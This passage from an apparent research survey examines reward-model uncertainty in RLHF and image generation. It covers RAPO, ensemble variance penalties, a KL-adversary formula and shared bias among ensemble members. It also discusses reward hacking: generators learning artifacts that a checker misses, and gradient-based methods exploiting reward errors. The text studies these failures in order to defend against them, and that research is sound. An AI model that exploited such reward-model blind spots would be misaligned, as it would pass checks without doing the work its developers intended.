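$$S(y) = \frac{R(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)} .$$

An uncertain answer with a below-average reward now gets a weaker push downward instead of an advantage. For small updates, moving each answer's probability in proportion to $S$ provably minimizes the chance of ending up with a worse model than the starting one. The practical method, RAPO, uses $S$ with an ordinary KL limit, so it does not keep the exact guarantee.

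In tests with the loosest KL limit, RAPO was the least likely of three methods to leave a model worse than it started. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of this was 64.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.3% with a variance penalty and 4.7% with RAPO. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 37.8%, 37.2% and 24.7%, respectively. These figures don't measure how much training improves a model when it succeeds.

The proof assumes that each reward equals the true reward plus random noise with a mean of zero, which rules out shared bias. The tests may also miss some shared bias. The reward models learned from 9,691 human comparisons in the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold reward came from AlpacaFarm's own reward model, which presumably learned from the same or similar comparisons. If so, a bias in the annotators' choices would affect both, and the tests wouldn't count it as a failure. Some of the 2025 experiments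 exclude shared bias by definition, because a language model gives a range of plausible scores for each answer and the midpoint of that range serves as the true reward.

The reward models also have a lot in common. To measure disagreement, Banerjee and colleagues used ten models that they call independently trained, but the appendix describes ten output layers, or heads, on one frozen Gemma-2B network. Each head multiplies the network's 2,048 final values by its own weights and adds the results. If the network represents a good answer and a bad answer by the same values, every head gives them the same score. For the later tests, the researchers trained twenty heads together with a single Llama network, but the models still shared everything except their last layer.

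Much of the measured disagreement was also irrelevant to ranking. On reasoning questions, the median variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer was 4.44, but the median variance of the score difference between two answers was only 0.01. The heads scored at different levels but agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better and by how much. Because RAPO uses the variance of individual scores, its weights could partly reflect these differences in level. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by training the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

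### One formula behind the usual penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are all versions of one rule. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over possible rewards. An imagined adversary can then choose a less favorable distribution, but pays a KL cost for moving away from $p$. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

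$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $\beta$ now sets the cost. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, a variance penalty whose strength follows from $\beta$.

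For image B, whose scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.57 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.40 with $\beta = 0.1$. The normal approximation can give much lower values. The three scores have an estimated variance of 0.09 (dividing by $k-1$, as Hahami and colleagues do), so with $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation is $0.6 - 0.45 = 0.15$, below all three scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71% for five models, and their formula gives 141% for the two models that TextNorm uses.

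Despite these problems with estimating the variance, Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as a default for small ensembles. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show that the penalty strength they recommend works best in practice.

The formula also does little to correct a wrong reward when the models agree. For image A, it lowers the reward from 0.80 only to 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$, although the true reward is 0.3. If all three scores were 0.8, the result would be 0.8 for every value of $\beta$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. If it doesn't, a better rule for combining the scores can't supply the missing information.

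### Looking for errors that the models share

One reply to this objection is to make ensembles more diverse. The experiment with different pretraining runs is good evidence that this helps. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models that combine several specialized parts, also cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles whose members adapted the inner layers of a shared network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads. In image generation, most of TextNorm's gain in accuracy came from its second reward model, which learned from different preferences. But even five pretraining runs didn't stop summaries from growing longer, and the four rewards in T2I-R1 still left a lot of room for ArtifactReward to improve realism.

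Uncertainty signals that don't depend on disagreement between reward models could help more when inputs are unfamiliar. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for distance from the training data, as BRAID's Gaussian-process version does. Hahami and colleagues also point to Bayesian last layers, which calculate a variance from a single reward model, and to quantile regression, which learns the whole range of likely rewards. Quantile regression can learn that people disagree about a type of picture, but it won't detect a mistake that all annotators make. Measuring distance won't reveal a mistake on a familiar type of picture either. Pictures with extra limbs are probably familiar, because preference models often train on generated images.

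Checking for a specific defect has the most direct evidence in images, because adding ArtifactReward improved realism in all five settings and at both model sizes. But someone has to notice the defect first. ArtifactReward also misranked 39 of the 202 pairs, and with long training a generator could learn to produce the artifacts that ArtifactReward misses.

Of these remedies, only collecting new human labels measures the shared bias directly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* leaves open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained the reward models on new human feedback. ArtifactReward is modest evidence that a few labels can help a lot when they target a known weakness.

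If developers label only the images on which the reward models disagree, they will miss the errors the models share, so they should also label some images that every model scores highly. Suppose people check 50 of these and find serious defects in 10. The estimated defect rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to justify stopping the training run. The annotators also need to judge image quality, whereas TextNorm's annotators mostly judged how well the image fit the prompt.

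### What carries over from text to images

The split into spread and bias is arithmetic, so it also applies to images. The warning about shared pretraining probably applies too. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetic scorer is a small network that uses CLIP's features. The three could therefore share errors that come from CLIP, even though an ensemble of them may look diverse because of their different names and training data. Repeating Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with image reward models would show how much this matters.

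The benefits measured in language experiments are harder to transfer to image generation. The language experiments mostly used five models trained for the same purpose, while image researchers often combine models with different purposes, such as an object detector and an aesthetic scorer. Their scores can differ even when each model does its own job perfectly. Ctrl-U differs even more from the language experiments because both of its predictions come from the same network. We therefore can't use the results on pretraining runs to estimate how many errors Ctrl-U catches, but they suggest that a single network provides little diversity.

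Image methods may also exploit reward errors more efficiently than language methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling and the reinforcement learning in the language experiments use only the reward model's score, whereas ControlNet++, Ctrl-U and SURE also use its gradient. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier hypothesis that using the gradient makes reward hacking more likely. If the hypothesis is right, the language results are too optimistic for these image methods.

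Human checks should be faster for images than for text. A person can spot a third arm in seconds, while checking the facts in a long answer can take much longer. For a generator trained with Ctrl-U, the most useful regions to check are those where the two extracted masks agree with each other but not with the requested mask, because Ctrl-U applies its corrections there at full strength.
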